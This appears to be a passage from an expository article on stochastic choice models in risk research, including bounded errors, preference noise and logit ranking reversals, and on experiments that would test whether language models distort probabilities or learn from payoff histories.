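A reversal would not prove that a chooser distorts probabilities. The argument that error cannot push a share across 50% assumes that errors are as likely to favour one option as the other. *Stochastic expected utility theory* (Blavatskyy, 2007) drops that assumption. In this theory, people make no error about a sure amount. They miscalculate a gamble's expected utility, but never so badly that they value it above its best payoff or below its worst. A 5% chance of $100 is worth $5 on average, so there is much more room to overvalue it than to undervalue it. The opposite is true of a 95% chance of $100.

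Blavatskyy draws the errors from a normal distribution, cut off at the best and worst payoffs, whose standard deviation before the cut is:

σ × (best utility − worst utility) × √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…)

Here σ is an error coefficient and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the payoffs. With linear utility and σ = 0.9, which is about the median of Blavatskyy's estimates for people choosing between gains, the chooser is equally likely to buy or refuse the 5% chance of $100 at about $15, and the 95% chance at about $85. The results for losses mirror these, so the fourfold pattern appears without probability weighting.

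The same chooser also reverses its preference in the common-ratio test. The value of the 80% chance of $4,000 is close to its maximum, so errors tend to lower it. They do not affect the sure $3,000, and the chooser takes the sure amount 62% of the time. In the second pair, errors affect both gambles, and the chooser takes the $3,000 option 43% of the time. An observer could easily mistake these figures for prospect theory's 78% and 44%.

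Blavatskyy refitted Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 data with two parameters per person for each theory. The error theory fitted 15 of the 25 participants better for gains and 14 of 25 for losses. In a noisier experiment by Gonzalez and Wu, it fitted all ten participants better. But with linear utility, the error theory predicts a value of exactly $100 for the coin flip for $200, so it needs a curved utility function to match the median of $76. Blavatskyy also left out loss aversion, because none of the datasets contained gambles that mixed gains with losses.

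The theories differ in when they predict the common-ratio reversal. Blavatskyy's errors produce it only if the gamble in the first pair wins at least half the time. For a choice between a sure $2,000 and a 40% chance of $5,000, the 1992 formulas predict a reversal, while Blavatskyy's chooser with linear utility favours the $5,000 prize both before and after the probabilities are quartered. The evidence from people fits Blavatskyy's prediction, since Loomes and Sugden found the effect at winning probabilities of 60%, 67% and 80%, but not at 40% or 50%. Researchers could test this on a language model by using a different pair of gambles in the same kind of experiment.

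Errors can also mislead when they are symmetrical. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) combines two kinds of noise. Preference noise makes a person's attitude to risk vary from one occasion to the next, and response noise makes them sometimes pick the option they like less. In the paper's example, a person chooses between a sure $5 and a coin flip for $10 or nothing. Their utility function is x^a, where a is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 1.4. The average value of a is 0.9, which is risk averse, yet the person takes the flip 53% of the time.

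This happens because the effects of high and low values of a do not cancel out. When a is 1.4, the flip is better by about 3 units of utility and the chooser takes it 95% of the time. When a is 0.4, the sure amount is better by only 0.65 units, and the chooser still takes the flip 34% of the time. Risk-seeking values of a therefore affect the count more than risk-averse ones. If one chooser has this preference noise and another has none, the one that gambles more often can be the more risk averse, so a comparison of their counts could rank them in the wrong order.

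Noise in the treatment of probabilities has a similar effect. Bhatia and Loomes consider a chooser with linear utility whose probability weighting fluctuates evenly around the true probabilities. Under their formulas, this chooser takes a 1% chance of $10 over a sure 10 cents about 54% of the time, but a 99% chance of $10 over a sure $9.90 only about 47% of the time. The chooser also shows a tiny reversal in a common-ratio test with prizes of $8 and $10. It picks a sure $8 over an 80% chance of $10 about 52.5% of the time, and a 25% chance of $8 over a 20% chance of $10 about 49.7% of the time.

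The table gives the number of independent answers needed to show that each share differs from 50%, with an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level.

| Account | Share choosing the safer option in each pair | Answers needed for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory with logit error | 78%, 44% | 25, 470 |
| Blavatskyy's bounded errors | 62%, 43% | 140, 410 |
| Bhatia and Loomes's two kinds of noise | 52.5%, 49.7% | 3,200, 170,000 |
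| Short-memory rule | 48.8%, 49.0% | 15,000, 20,000 |

With about 500 answers per pair, the noise in Bhatia and Loomes's example is unlikely to produce a large reversal, although stronger noise or larger payoffs could change the figures. Bounded errors are still a serious alternative explanation.

The danger is greater when researchers fit a formula. In simulations, Bhatia and Loomes found that when a fit allowed only for response noise, risk-neutral choosers looked risk averse, and choosers who weighted probabilities correctly on average seemed to overweight small ones. Fits that allowed for both kinds of noise recovered the true values. But researchers have to know the form of the noise, and Bhatia and Loomes acknowledge that researchers cannot yet infer it from choices alone.

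Experimenters can control noise better in language models than in people. If a model answers one fixed prompt with a single token, its logits stay practically the same and only the sampled token varies, which is response noise. If it reasons first, the reasoning may lead to a different attitude each time, which works like preference noise. Pooling the answers to several wordings has the same effect. Fitting each wording separately, and comparing single-token answers with reasoned ones, would show how much of an apparent distortion comes from this variation.

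### When more risk aversion looks like less

Even ordinary logit error can put choosers in the wrong order. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2018, consider a gamble that pays $1 with probability 90% and $60 with probability 10%. The alternative is a sure $5. They use a standard utility function, where r is the risk-aversion coefficient:

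u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

The table applies the logit rule with a noise scale of 1.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Share choosing the gamble | Certainty equivalent of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | $6.90 |
| 0.75 | 22% | $1.93 |
| 2 | 33% | $1.11 |
| 5 | 44% | $1.03 |

When the risk-aversion coefficient r is above about 0.75, a more risk-averse chooser gambles more often. The formula gives all these payoffs smaller utilities as r rises, so the difference between the options shrinks while the noise stays the same. Certainty equivalents still rank choosers correctly by risk aversion, because they depend on where a chooser is indifferent and not on how strongly the utility difference affects its answers. This is a good reason to vary the sure amount instead of comparing models on one question.

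Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to put the randomness into the risk-aversion coefficient, so that a more risk-averse chooser always gambles less. On choices by 253 people, the average estimated coefficient was 0.75 with their method and 0.66 with the usual one. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.87 with their method and 1.46 with the usual one.

Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, reply that the gap does not show which estimate is wrong. They generated artificial choices from each model 1,000 times and fitted both models to them. Each model recovered the true coefficient when its own assumption about the noise held. When the usual model generated the choices with a coefficient of 0.661, it recovered 0.661 and the rival model gave 0.696. When the rival model generated them with a coefficient of 0.752, it recovered 0.752 and the usual model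 gave 0.676.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism of the usual model but think the criticism sets too strict a standard for some pairs of gambles. If two gambles have the same worst payoff and differ only in their best ones, an extremely cautious chooser has almost no preference between them, so should choose nearly at random. Keffert and Schweizer also found that estimates for different people bunched together when the analysis gave everyone the same noise scale. Giving each person their own scale mostly brought the estimates into line with those from other methods. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, similarly conclude that the distortion arises when an analysis imposes one noise scale on tasks that need different ones.

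Comparisons of language models should therefore estimate the noise separately for each model. Buchanan and Foster did this by fitting a decisiveness to each one. Their quadratic utility formula also avoids the reversal in the table, because raising its risk-aversion coefficient always lowers the value of a riskier, higher-return portfolio relative to a safer one. Comparisons of raw choice frequencies don't correct for differences in noise and remain open to the reversal.

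### Two theories in one set of answers

The search for a single winning theory may be a mistake. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, let both theories explain the same data. Their 158 students each faced 60 pairs of gambles, framed as gains, as losses from an initial sum, or as a mixture of the two, and made 9,311 choices that did not express indifference. The computer randomly decided which gamble appeared on the left. For each choice, the analysis calculated:

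chance of the choice = q × (its chance under expected utility) + (1 − q) × (its chance under prospect theory)

It then found the weight q and the parameters of both theories that made the observed choices most likely. The estimate of q was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.69, so neither theory clearly had the larger weight.

Allowing for a mixture also changed the prospect-theory estimates. With prospect theory fitted to every choice, the loss-aversion factor was 1.38 and the weighting exponent was 0.91, close to no distortion. In the mixture they were 5.78 and 0.68. Choices that fit expected utility had apparently diluted the signs of prospect theory in the rest. The loss-aversion estimate is imprecise, however, with an interval from 2.6 to 9.0. The weight q also does not mean that 55% of the students were expected-utility maximisers, because the same student could follow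 different theories in different choices.

A language model could produce a mixture of choices by calculating expected value in some replies and reacting to the wording in others. Suppose it calculates in 40% of replies and follows the prospect-theory formulas without error in the other 60%. It would take the sure $3,000 in 60% of its answers to the first pair and the 25% chance of $3,000 in none of its answers to the second, so its modal choice would reverse. If it instead calculated in 60% of replies and followed prospect theory in 40%, it would take the sure $3,000 in only 40% of its answers to the first pair, and its modal choice would no longer reverse.

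More queries would measure the 60% or 40% more precisely but would not reveal the mixture. Researchers could look for it by comparing the choices in replies that contain a calculation with the choices in replies that do not. They could also describe the same final amounts as gains in some prompts and as losses from an initial sum in others, as Harrison and Rutström did. Expected utility, applied to final amounts, predicts the same choices in both, so choices that change with the description would suggest a reference point.

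### An experiment that separates the horizons

These analyses of frequencies can't show that a model learns from payoffs. To show that, an experimenter has to change the payoffs the model sees while holding everything else fixed. One way is to offer the model a choice between a sure $100 and a coin flip for $200 or nothing, state the odds, and add a record of what both options paid in the last h rounds. The experimenter prepares the records in pairs that differ only in the latest coin flip, which pays $200 in one record and nothing in the other. The swing is the difference between the two records in how often the model picks the sure $100.

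Expected utility and prospect theory both predict a swing of zero, because the stated odds make the record irrelevant. With k = 1, a version of Perepelitsa's rule that uses both payoffs gives the sure option a pull of 100 + 100 = 200, and gives the flip a pull of 300 after a win and 100 after a payoff of nothing. The learner picks the sure option 200/500, or 40%, of the time after a win and 200/300, or 67%, of the time after a payoff of nothing. Its swing is 27 points however long the record is. A learner that averages all h payoffs has the same swing at h = 1, but its swing falls to about 25/h points as h grows, because the latest flip matters less.

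| Change | Expected utility with error | Prospect theory with error | Short-memory rule, k = 1 | Learner that averages all h payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N rises from 50 to 5,000 | no shift in shares | no shift | no shift | no shift |
| h rises from 1 to 100 | swing stays at 0 | swing stays at 0 | swing stays at 27 points | swing falls from 27 points to 0.25 |
| Temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, at h = 1 | shares move away from 50%, swing stays at 0 | shares move away from 50%, swing stays at 0 | swing rises to 49 points | swing rises to 49 points |

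The temperature row assumes single-token answers.

To test N, the experimenter would give the model the same prompt 5,000 times, each in a new conversation, and compare the share of answers choosing a given option in the first 50, the first 500 and all 5,000. The 95% margin of error shrinks from about 14 percentage points to 4.4 and then 1.4. Any larger drift would mean that the queries were not independent, perhaps because the provider had changed the model or the system had kept a memory between conversations, and would not be evidence for expected utility.

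To test the effect of h, the experimenter could use records of 1, 10 and 100 rounds and collect 500 answers for each ending at each length, or 3,000 in total. Half of the prompts would list the sure option first and half would list the coin flip first, with results reported separately for each order. At h = 10 and h = 100, the experimenter would do better to create 250 different pairs of records and ask about each once per order than to ask about one pair hundreds of times. Only one pair exists at h = 1, so the experimenter would have to ask about it repeatedly.

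With 500 answers per ending, the margin of error on a swing is about 6 points. Detecting a swing of 27 points takes only about 50 answers per ending. With 500, there is also an 80% chance of detecting a learner that remembers three rounds, whose swing is about 9 points. The experiment could therefore show a large swing disappearing, but it couldn't confirm the exact rate of decline for a learner that uses everything, because detecting a swing of 2.5 points at h = 10 would take about 6,300 answers per ending.

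A swing could also shrink because a long prompt makes the model answer more randomly. To check for this, the experimenter could vary the sure amount between $90 and $110 at each length. If this $20 difference affects the answers as much at h = 100 as at h = 1 while the swing collapses, the model has stopped following the latest payoff rather than become more random.

The experimenter could test the effect of temperature with an open-weight model. For single-token answers in the common-ratio test, halving the temperature would move the prospect-theory shares from 78% to 92% and from 44% to 37%, and the expected-utility shares from 27% to 12% and from 44% to 38%. The modal choices would stay the same. With written reasoning, a lower temperature also reduces the variety of the reasoning. If a reversal disappears at the lower temperature, preference noise becomes a plausible but not certain cause,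 because temperature can change a reasoning model's modal choice in other ways.

A falling swing would show that the model averages payoffs, but not that its choices approach expected utility. Beggs's learners also settle with experience, many of them on values that violate independence. The experiment therefore also needs the common-ratio test, with 500 answers per pair at h = 20 and h = 100. Records of either length can match probabilities of 80%, 25% and 20% exactly, so sampling error in the records cannot cause a difference between the two lengths.

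Learning-type convergence would require two results at a fixed N and temperature. The swing must be large at h = 1 and close to zero at h = 100, and the modal choices in the common-ratio test must conflict with expected utility at h = 20 but agree with it at h = 100. If the swing disappears but the modal choices still conflict with expected utility at h = 100, the model has converged on something other than expected utility. If the swing is already zero at h = 1, as it would be for a model that multiplies the stated payoffs by their probabilities, the model's choices show no learning that could converge.

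Leaving out the stated odds would force the model to use the record. Even a chooser that calculates expected value would then show a swing, because one more win changes its estimate of the odds. The swing would shrink as h grows for a prospect-theory chooser too, so the common-ratio test would have to distinguish the two. People's choices may also follow different rules in the two versions. Kudryavtsev and Pavlodsky (2012), in *Description-based and experience-based decisions*, gave 75 students both kinds of task and found that prospect theory best predicted their choices from descriptions, while a learning model best predicted their choices from experience. After each payoff, the learning model moves its estimate of an option by a fixed fraction of the gap between the payoff and the old estimate. With a fraction of 1, only the last payoff counts, and with a fraction of 0.1, the last ten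 carry about 65% of the weight. Fitting this fraction at each history length would show whether a language model's effective memory grows with the record or stays the same.
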